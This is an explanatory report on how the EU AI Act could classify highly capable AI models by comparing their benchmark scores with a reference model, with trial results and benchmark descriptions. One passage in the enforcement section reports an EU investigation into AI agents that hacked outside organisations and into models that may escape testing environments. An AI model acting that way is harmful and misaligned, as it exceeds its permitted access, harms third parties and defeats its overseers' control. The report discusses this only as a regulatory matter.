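# Classifying AI models by comparing them with a reference model on selected benchmarks

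## What the law asks, and where a reference model comes in

Some AI rules apply only to the most capable models, so somebody has to decide which models they cover. One way is for a regulator to choose an existing model as the reference model and run it and the new model on the same benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of hard science questions with known answers. If the new model scores at least as high as the reference model, the regulator classifies it as highly capable.

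The most detailed version of this method comes from the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the Commission statement in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

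The Act calls this smaller group general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), a model has these if its capabilities equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

That definition compares a model only with other models. It sets no score, list of skills or level of danger, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve, and a model that met it one year can fall short later without having changed. The word "recorded" also presupposes that somebody has measured the leading models. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or which of their capabilities matter. If only the single best model counts, almost no other model will ever match it, but if a dozen count, a model only has to match the weakest of them.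 Using a reference model settles the first question by replacing a vague group with one named model whose scores are known, and the choice of benchmarks settles the second.

### Two routes into the class, and a presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of experts that advises on the Act.

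Benchmarks are relevant to both routes. Under 1(a), they are one way to establish whether a model has the required capabilities, which is the only test. Under 1(b), the Commission makes an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include capability benchmarks but also quite different considerations. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble of the EU AI Act, gives examples such as the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. So a model with middling test scores and an enormous user base could enter the class by route 1(b). A comparison with a reference model is therefore much better suited to 1(a).

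Neither route has a numerical threshold, but paragraph 2 sets one for training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion. The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and anything else providers do before deployment to make the model more capable.

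Under paragraph 3, the Commission must amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technical progress makes that necessary. It does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it can adopt without reopening the Act itself. The paragraph refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 lists none. The Act calls for benchmarks but does not name a benchmark, a passing score or a reference model, and leaves those choices to the Commission.

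### Why the law counts training operations

The law uses training compute, the number of operations spent on training a model, as a stand-in for the model's capabilities. Recital 111 describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the early case for this measure. It argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, is quantifiable, and can be measured by a regulator early in a model's life and verified by outsiders.

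A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test on benchmarks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore propose that providers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Compute is also harder to understate than a test score, which a provider can lower by running the test badly.

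Because compute is only correlated with capability, the threshold can misclassify models in both directions. A developer can use a great deal of compute inefficiently, or on poor data, and get a mediocre model that the law presumes to be among the most advanced. Another developer with better methods can outperform its rivals with less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as the developments that undermine the threshold. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it does not mention the training of the larger model, which is where most of the ability came from. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can greatly improve its mathematics and programming with comparatively little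 extra compute.

The definition in Article 3(64) also changes as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. As chips get cheaper, the presumption will cover more models that are not among the most advanced. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models, but it would still judge them by training compute, so it would still miss capable models trained efficiently and include weaker ones trained inefficiently.

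### The proposal for the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's science service. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts in close collaboration with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In October 2025, the JRC released six studies from this work. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), is the fullest account so far of how to classify models against a reference model.

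They argue against relying on compute alone because capability can depend heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Benchmark scores reflect data quality along with everything else that went into the model. They describe their approach as only "potentially" more robust than compute or model size, and recommend it as one part of a wider assessment.

1. The regulator chooses a reference model, on legal, policy and risk grounds.
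2. It chooses a benchmark set, which is the group of benchmarks for the comparison. The benchmarks should cover diverse general abilities and should not show saturation, the state in which the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Where a benchmark costs too much to run whole, a question sample (a fixed part of its questions) can replace it.
3. Providers or the regulator run the models under one written set of instructions, so that elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, token limits and other settings that bring out what a model can do, is the same for all. A model that does badly on the cheaper benchmarks drops out at this stage.
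4. A formula weights each model's scores and adds them into one number, the composite score.
5. The reference model's composite score is the threshold. A model at or above it counts as having high-impact capabilities.
6. Every six months the regulator reviews the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions.

The report is an external study and is not legally binding. Its editors state that its content is the opinion of its authors, not the position of the Commission or of the JRC editors. The report sets out to measure high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them, and leaves out of scope the legal question of whether the method is a suitable technical tool for classifying models under Article 51. A provider whose model scored below the threshold could offer the result as evidence, but could not rely on this report to claim that the law accepts the test. The authors also ask that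 any policy built on the method leave room to replace it when better techniques appear.

### The 33-model trial

To show that the procedure can work, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks, with results as of February 2025. They used MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge questions with ten options each), GPQA Diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), MATH level 5 (the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The full proposal also suggests two benchmarks in which models work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks, but the trial left these out. The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a choice that Hobbhahn and colleagues call arbitrary.

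GPT-4o's composite score came to 0.993, on a scale where zero is the average of the 33 models. Eight models scored higher and 24 scored lower. These are seven of the 33 rows, with benchmark scores in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.107 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.108 |
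| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.523 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | −1.752 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.658 |

The authors call the trial a mock example and a proof of concept with "many known failures". The worst concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. It finished 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, before submitting an answer. In a real classification, this elicitation failure would have put R1 far below the line for reasons unrelated to its ability. The authors warn that there may be more such cases. QwQ-32B-Preview looks like one, since it scored 80.5% on HumanEval but under 3% on each of the other three benchmarks.

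Where data were missing, "a small number of entries" were imputed, meaning they were estimated statistically from the pattern in the remaining scores. The table does not mark which entries these are. It lists Llama 2 7B, a small and weak model, at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview at 73.0%. That is hard to believe as a test result. Imputation would explain it, but so would a fault in the run. The table also gives no standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in a score that comes from having a limited number of questions. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether Mistral Large, 0.051 below GPT-4o, is really the weaker model.

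So the trial is good evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but weak evidence about any particular model. It still helps show how much a model's measured capability can differ from what its training compute would suggest. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is almost four times the legal threshold, so the law presumes the model has high-impact capabilities. In the trial, however, it scored well below GPT-4o.

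Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored above both Llama and GPT-4o, even though its size suggests that its training compute could be below the threshold. Training compute grows roughly with the amount of training text times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The names of Qwen and Llama give their parameter counts in billions. Trained on the same amount of text as Llama, a model with 72 billion parameters would need about 0.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is small and may be chance, but its lead over Llama, which is more than five times its size, is considerably larger.

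The reference model determines which of the two verdicts on Llama is right. Llama would pass if compared with a model much weaker than GPT-4o. But the two measures rank Llama and Qwen differently whichever reference model is used.

### Where the EU thresholds stand in late 2026

The Commission has known about the weakness of the compute threshold for some time. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

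An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk to a "de-prioritised" list. MLex saw the note, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises MLex's report, adding that it was unclear whether de-prioritised items would have to wait beyond 2026. This order was less favourable to the reference-model method, because a review of the threshold can end with only a new number, while a benchmark test would more naturally be introduced with the criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

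The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Public reporting shows no delegated act on the threshold since then, so the 10^25 presumption appears to remain as originally written.

Enforcement still began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The power to run evaluations matters most here because the Office could use it to carry out a benchmark comparison itself instead of relying on a provider's scores. But the Office has no agreed method for doing this. As of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's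 *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points providers to the voluntary Code of Practice, which uses reference models for a different purpose, to support claims to lighter duties.

In practice, the Commission already treats some companies as the makers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in October that it had sent questions about safety to about ten such firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty. She also said that the models had become so advanced that assessing them was getting harder (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Choosing those ten or so firms required a judgement about who is at the frontier, and a provider just outside the group has no published score to check its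 position against.

The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. In this first real dispute, the open question is whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case is unlikely to test how the EU classifies models, because nobody doubts that these two companies build highly capable ones. A model nearer the threshold would test that, and the scientific panel could bring one forward. The European Commission reports that the panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. If the panel sends the Commission a qualified alert about a model below 10^25 operations, it will have to argue that the model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. For capabilities, that means naming the comparison model and the tests.

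## Choosing the reference model and moving it over time

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose a reference model that it considers just on the border of being highly capable. This model is then the weakest member of the most advanced group, and the threshold stays fixed as stronger models appear, until the regulator next revises it. Each revision should again place the threshold between the least capable model inside the group and the most capable one outside it.

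This rule requires the regulator to decide which model sits on the border before any testing starts, because benchmark scores can rank models but can't show where the border lies. The regulator can then classify the other models by comparing their scores with that model's. The proposal doesn't explain how to choose the border model. One way would be to start from the legal duties and identify the weakest model whose provider should be assessing risks such as cyber offence and loss of control.

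### How much depends on the choice

In the 33-model trial, changing the reference model moves only the threshold, not the composite scores, so the effect is easy to count. The counts below include the reference model.

| Reference model | Composite score | Models at or above it | Nearest other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.792 | 2 | o1-mini, 0.267 below |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.779 | 6 | DeepSeek-V3, 0.048 above |
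| GPT-4o | 0.993 | 9 | Mistral Large, 0.051 below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 13 | Claude 3 Opus, 0.030 below |

The strictest of these choices covers two models, both from OpenAI. The loosest covers 13 models from eight companies, including Mistral, Amazon and Meta, which have no models above the GPT-4o threshold. A regulator could have defended any of the four in early 2025, because the Act doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. For three of the four, another model scores within about 0.05 of the threshold, so a small error in one score could add a model to the class or remove one.

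If GPT-4o is the reference model, the benchmark and compute tests disagree about Llama 3.1 405B, which scores below GPT-4o but has an estimated training compute well above 10^25 operations. Making Llama the reference model would remove the conflict, but the regulator would then be setting the benchmark threshold to fit the compute figure, even though benchmarks were meant to correct for the weaknesses of compute.

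The reference model also has to fit the rest of the procedure, including any preliminary screening. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH level 5 before running the costlier benchmarks. These illustrative cut-offs suit GPT-4o, which scored somewhat higher on all three. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, so it would be dropped even if it were the reference model. If o1-preview were the reference model, the cut-offs would be too low, and many models with no chance of qualifying would go on to the expensive benchmarks.

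According to the paper on the trial, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o by July 2025. Neither was among the 33 models in the trial, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, gives some idea of how strict such a threshold would have been. In September 2026, the index put o1 at 142.7, Claude Sonnet 4 at 142.3, and o3-mini, the top model in the trial, at 141.5. A threshold at o1 might therefore have excluded all 33 models, although o1's lead over o3-mini is small enough to be due to chance.

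### Fixing the exact model and settings

The name "GPT-4o" is too vague for a legal threshold. The trial lists its reference model under that name with no date, although it gives dates for several other models. Epoch AI scores three versions separately, at 128.80 for May 2024, 129.05 for August and 129.36 for November. Under a rule that compares only the central scores, Llama 3.1 405B, at 128.97, would pass against the May version and fail against the August one, even though Epoch's 90% intervals for these models are more than six points wide, which is too wide to distinguish the models reliably.

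Some names cover larger changes. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June 2024 version scores 130.0 on Epoch's index and the October version 134.3, with eleven other models between them. Later versions can also score lower. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about four points below the March version, though the margins of error are wide. A regulator therefore needs to specify the version by date and can't assume that a later one is an adequate substitute.

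The regulator also has to decide how long the model may reason before answering. GPT-4o has no setting for this, but many newer models do. Epoch AI lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens, and at a maximum setting. The regulator could name one setting for the reference model, or it could do as Epoch AI does and take the highest score on each benchmark across all settings, while keeping versions with different release dates separate. The Act concerns what a model is capable of, and the highest score is closer to that. But the best results on different benchmarks may come from different settings, giving a total that no single setting achieved.

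Tools raise a similar problem on benchmarks where the model works as an agent. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and would update these as common practice improves. But if new models get the improved tools while the reference model keeps its old score, the test becomes easier to pass without anyone deciding to relax it. The regulator therefore has to rerun the reference model whenever it changes the tools or prompts.

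The date of the scores also matters, especially with a composite index that its publisher recalculates as new results come in. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 in one edition of Epoch's index and 162.5 in another, so a threshold from one edition is not comparable with a new model's score from another.

### When the provider withdraws the model

A regulator can rerun the reference model only while somebody still offers it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 in April 2026 and retired it on 15 June, less than thirteen months after its release. OpenAI will shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It announced this three months ahead, although it says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. So a regulator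 that had followed the 2025 proposal closely could already have lost access to its reference model.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. That may be good advice for a software developer, but a regulator that followed it would set a much higher threshold. An earlier model in the same line, GPT-5.6 Luna, already scores 156.2 on Epoch's index, about 27 points above GPT-4o.

The regulator could instead arrange for continued access, since OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. It could also keep the old scores and freeze the tests that produced them, but then it couldn't replace a benchmark or improve the tools. It would be more dependable to choose a reference model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because the provider can't withdraw a copy that the regulator already holds.

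An open model can serve as a border model without being the best available. GLM-5.2, which Epoch AI lists as having open weights, scored 152.0 in September 2026, about ten points behind the leader. Whether that is too far behind depends on how broadly the regulator defines the most advanced group. The regulator should also run the model on its own machines, because hosting companies may run the same weights slightly differently.

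### Updating the threshold every six months

The rise in scores on Epoch's index shows why Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to revise the threshold as often as every six months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 128.8, and o1, released that December, scores 142.7. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the highest score in Epoch's September 2026 table, at 162.5. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or about seven points every six months.

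The leading model changes more often than the reference model is reviewed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A reference model chosen because it was the leader would usually lose that position well before the next review. A border model avoids this problem, but it still falls further behind the leader over time. In July 2025, o1 was about five points behind the leader on Epoch's index. With the top score rising by seven points every six months, that gap would more than double before the next review.

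Epoch AI's figures can be used to test both a frozen threshold and a moving one. Suppose a regulator had chosen o1 as the reference model in mid-July 2025. Nine models in Epoch's table would have qualified then, including o1 itself and counting dated versions separately. If the regulator had left the threshold unchanged, 85 would have qualified by September 2026, including every 2026 release in the table except Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which would have missed it by less than 0.3 points.

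If the regulator had moved the threshold to stay the same five points or so behind the leader, the class would have contained eight models by September 2026, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. All nine original members would have dropped out, and Google, Meta and xAI would have had no model in the class. These counts are rough because Epoch's scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, but that is far too small to explain the difference between 8 and 85.

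Hobbhahn and colleagues don't propose a fixed distance from the leader, so a regulator could decide that several companies had caught up and that the most advanced group should be larger. It would have to make that judgement again at every review, and after the first review it would know which companies each possible threshold would affect.

### Whether a model should be able to drop out

Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will lose their classification when the threshold rises. The objection is that a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one appears. A model that could help someone break into a computer network in January can probably still do so in July, when its provider may no longer have the extra duties.

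GPT-5 shows how long the resulting gap could last. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it had the highest score on Epoch's index. If reviews took place every January and July and the threshold were about five points below the leader's score, GPT-5 would have dropped just below the threshold in January 2026. OpenAI is keeping it available to developers until 11 December 2026. It would have been in the class for about five months, then outside it for about eleven while customers were still using it.

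Defenders of a moving threshold can point to Article 3(64) of the Act, whose definition depends on whether a model matches the most advanced models. By September 2026 o1 was 20 points behind the leader, so a threshold frozen at o1 would no longer measure what the definition describes. It would also cover nearly every new model, including ones that are cheap to run, although the Act reserves the extra duties for a smaller group. The 10^25 presumption stays fixed between amendments, but it is only a proxy for capability, and the Commission has to keep it up to date.

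The counter-reply is that the Act compares capabilities in order to control harm. Its definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, according to *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. A competitor's stronger model doesn't reduce those effects. More people can also run models of a given ability as time passes, which is a poor reason to regulate those models less. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index ten months after GPT-4o came out.

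Bas gives a better reason for raising a threshold in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note written while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Bas argues that regulators should gradually give older models lower priority, without abandoning them, as people come to understand the risks of existing models and how to manage them. The note is about compute thresholds, but the argument also applies to benchmark scores. It would justify raising the threshold on evidence that defences had caught up, for instance that companies had fixed the kinds of software flaw that an older model can find, but not simply because a stronger model had been released.

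Bas also lists better algorithms and cheaper hardware as pressures to lower a compute threshold over time, because both make a given ability easier to reach. A benchmark threshold doesn't need to fall for these reasons, because benchmarks measure the ability directly. This fits with Hobbhahn and colleagues' view that lowering the threshold would make little sense while models keep improving.

The regulator could soften the conflict in at least two ways. It could let models keep their classification for as long as they remain available, and apply each new threshold only to new releases. GPT-5 would then have stayed in the class, but some results would look odd. For example, the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro released in August 2026 is about five points stronger than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but it would have missed the threshold set that July, so its provider would not have had the extra duties.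 The regulator could also have two thresholds, a moving one for the comparison in Article 3(64) and a frozen one for specific dangers. The frozen one would probably need another legal basis. The closest the Act now offers is the Commission's power under Article 51(1)(b) to classify a model by its impact, which the Commission could use to keep a widely used older model in the class.

The compute presumption would also keep some models in the category. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. If that is right, GPT-5 would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities however the benchmark threshold changed, unless its provider successfully contested the presumption.

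Dropping out would matter most for capable models trained with less compute, several of which have open weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, was trained with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations by Epoch's estimate, less than half the legal compute threshold. It scored 146.1, enough to qualify against o1 but not against the higher threshold of January 2026. Its provider would have had the extra duties for about two months, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using it indefinitely.

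## What the benchmarks measure

Once a regulator has chosen a reference model, another model is considered as capable if it scores as high on particular benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest the four benchmarks from the 33-model trial, plus two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench. In the agent benchmarks, the model uses tools over many steps to complete a longer task.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | What the model produces | Score from guessing | Human result |
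|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | A choice from up to ten options | About 11% | None reported |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | A choice from four options | 25% | Non-experts 34%, experts 65%, both on larger sets |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | A short final answer | Near zero | 40% to 90% on 20 problems of all levels |
| HumanEval | 164 | A Python function | Near zero | None reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A change to existing software | Near zero | A developer has solved each task |
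| MLE-bench | 75 | A file of predictions | Near zero | Medal lines from human contestants |

Comparing scores with the level expected from random guessing helps to spot failed runs. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low, but running out of tokens can, because an unanswered question scores zero. Llama 2 7B's 8.3% on MMLU-Pro is also below the guessing level, perhaps for a similar reason. A regulator could treat any score below that level as a sign that something went wrong and check the transcripts before using it.

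### MMLU-Pro

MMLU is an older benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. By early 2024 the best models scored between 86% and 87%, which made them hard to tell apart. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the benchmark to be harder.

MMLU-Pro merges MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and leaves out the easy questions. Its developers ran eight small models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and dropped every question that more than four of them got right. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including more than half of the history and psychology questions but only 16% of the mathematics ones. The developers then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. In the finished benchmark, 57% of the questions come from MMLU and 34% from the website.

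The new questions in MMLU-Pro changed the balance of subjects. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up 39% of the benchmark, and history only 3%. If every question counts equally, improving at calculation will raise a model's score much more than improving at history.

Most questions have ten options. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which are meant to be plausible. A question in the same style might ask how much energy a kettle uses in one minute if it draws 10 amps at 230 volts. The right answer is 138 kilojoules. A wrong option might be 2.3 kilojoules, the result of forgetting to convert the minute to seconds.

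Adding options also created errors, because some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Experts checked the questions, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro helped them find suspicious options. They found 2,266 correct options marked wrong, 844 wrong answers in the key, and 1,263 unsuitable questions, such as ones that needed a missing picture. Removing the faulty options left 17% of questions with fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores about 11% instead of 10%.

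The answer key still contains some errors. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and about 2% of these had a wrong answer in the key. GPT-4o got 27.4% of the whole benchmark wrong, so these errors would affect roughly 0.5% of all questions, or about 65. This estimate is based on only two or three faulty questions. It also leaves out any question where GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the true figure could be higher.

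In another 8% of the mistakes, GPT-4o chose no option, produced garbled text or gave its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. These mistakes lowered its total score by about two points, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. The scoring program looks for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". If it finds none, it picks an option at random, so even a model that never answered would score about 11%. The 33-model trial evidently didn't use this rule, because QwQ-32B-Preview scored under 3%.

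Models score higher on MMLU-Pro when they work through a problem before answering, a method called chain of thought. This raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6%, and Llama 3 8B's from 31.5% to 35.4%. On the original MMLU, it raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points and lowered Llama's. MMLU-Pro therefore measures reasoning as well as recall, and reasoning contributes more to some models' scores than to others'.

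The options still give a model help that it wouldn't have in real work. In one physics question, GPT-4o calculated a focal length of 26.5 inches, found that this wasn't an option, and chose the nearest one, 25.2 inches. The correct answer was 35.2 inches. Because 26.5 wasn't on the list, a more careful model could have recognized that its calculation was wrong and tried again.

A high score on MMLU-Pro is good evidence of broad textbook knowledge and the ability to solve multi-step exam problems. It provides little evidence of whether a model can write a long analysis or notice that a problem is badly posed. The total can also hide differences between subjects. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o was the best model in every subject, but in their results Claude 3 Opus did better in law, by 53.5% to 51.0%. With 1,101 law questions, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

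### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023. The name is short for "Google-Proof Q&A", because the questions are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, wrote the questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry.

An expert in the same field tried to answer each question and gave feedback, the author revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with free access to the web. The main set has 448 questions. The Diamond set contains 198 of these that the expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

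A question in this style might describe a starting compound and three reagents added in turn, then ask how many distinct carbon signals the final product's spectrum will show. The model has to work out each reaction, determine the final product's structure, and use its symmetry to count the signals. It chooses from four options, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that highly skilled and motivated non-experts got 34% right, which is not far above guessing, while experts in the right field got about 65%. Neither figure applies to Diamond, because its questions were selected based on these same people's answers. The experts would score high on Diamond and the non-experts low, however difficult the questions were. A fair human baseline would require testing new people.

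The same survey gives an "estimated objectivity" of 74%, based on expert assessment. On that estimate, about a quarter of the main set, or more than 100 questions, may lack an answer that experts would agree is right. Diamond should contain fewer of these, since two experts are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer as the key by accident. But the selection rule also requires non-experts to fail, which lets some bad questions through because non-experts also fail on questions with a faulty key. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some Diamond questions might be unanswerable or have incorrect labels.

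With four options, guessing makes up a large part of a middling score. If a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score about *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. On this basis, GPT-4o, which scored 43.9% in the trial, knew about 25% of the answers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 35.9%, knew about 15%. This estimate is crude because a model can often exclude one or two options without knowing the answer, but it shows that a gap of eight points can reflect a large difference in knowledge.

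It is also small, so each question is worth half a percentage point. GPT-4o's two-point lead over Mistral Large in the trial was equal to about four questions.

A high score shows that a model can solve difficult, self-contained problems in three sciences. These problems are closer to the knowledge behind biological and chemical risks than most exam questions are, but they don't test laboratory work, experimental design or any of the practical steps needed to turn an answer into a result.

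### MATH level 5

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The test set has 1,324 problems at level 5.

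Difficulty levels in MATH are relative to the subject. A level 5 problem in prealgebra is among the hardest in prealgebra, but could be easier than a level 3 problem in intermediate algebra. So "MATH level 5" contains the hard problems from both easy and difficult subjects. Many of these problems are comparable to those on the AIME, an invitational contest for students who did well in an earlier round.

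An easy problem of this kind might ask how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5. The answer is 15, and the model has to produce it without options to choose from. Guessing therefore barely helps, though an occasional guess at a small whole number will be right.

The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and the scoring program compares only that answer with the key. The program has rules for treating different forms as equal. It accepts 0.5 for 1/2, ignores spaces, and accepts answers that leave out units or list the factors of a polynomial in another order. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the rules cover nearly all equivalent forms. A model that uses one of the remaining forms loses the point for a correct answer. This could favour models trained to write answers in the expected style.

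The program checks only the final answer, so a model can also get credit for a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number. This is more likely with competition problems, because many have small whole-number answers and a solver can sometimes find the answer by spotting a pattern in a few cases. Requiring a proof would expose the wrong argument, but proofs are much harder to mark automatically.

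For a human baseline, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who doesn't like mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. GPT-4o's 47.6% on level 5 can't be compared well with these results, because the sample is too small to be precise and the 20 problems came from all five levels. About a quarter of the test set is level 5, so each student probably saw around five such problems.

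The paper also includes a forecast relevant to the debate about training compute. The best model tested scored 6.9%, and the researchers estimated that, on the trend at the time, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. No model is anywhere near that size, but GPT-4o scored above 40% on the hardest level alone. Part of the change is in how models use written working. Asking models to write out a solution first made their answers worse in 2021, but three years later it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points.

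A high score on level 5 shows skill at finding short answers to well-posed school competition problems. It is weaker evidence of skill in proofs, research mathematics or everyday quantitative work, where someone must first decide what to calculate.

### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tests models on 164 small programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand. They did not use existing problems because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing website that contains solutions to many public exercises.

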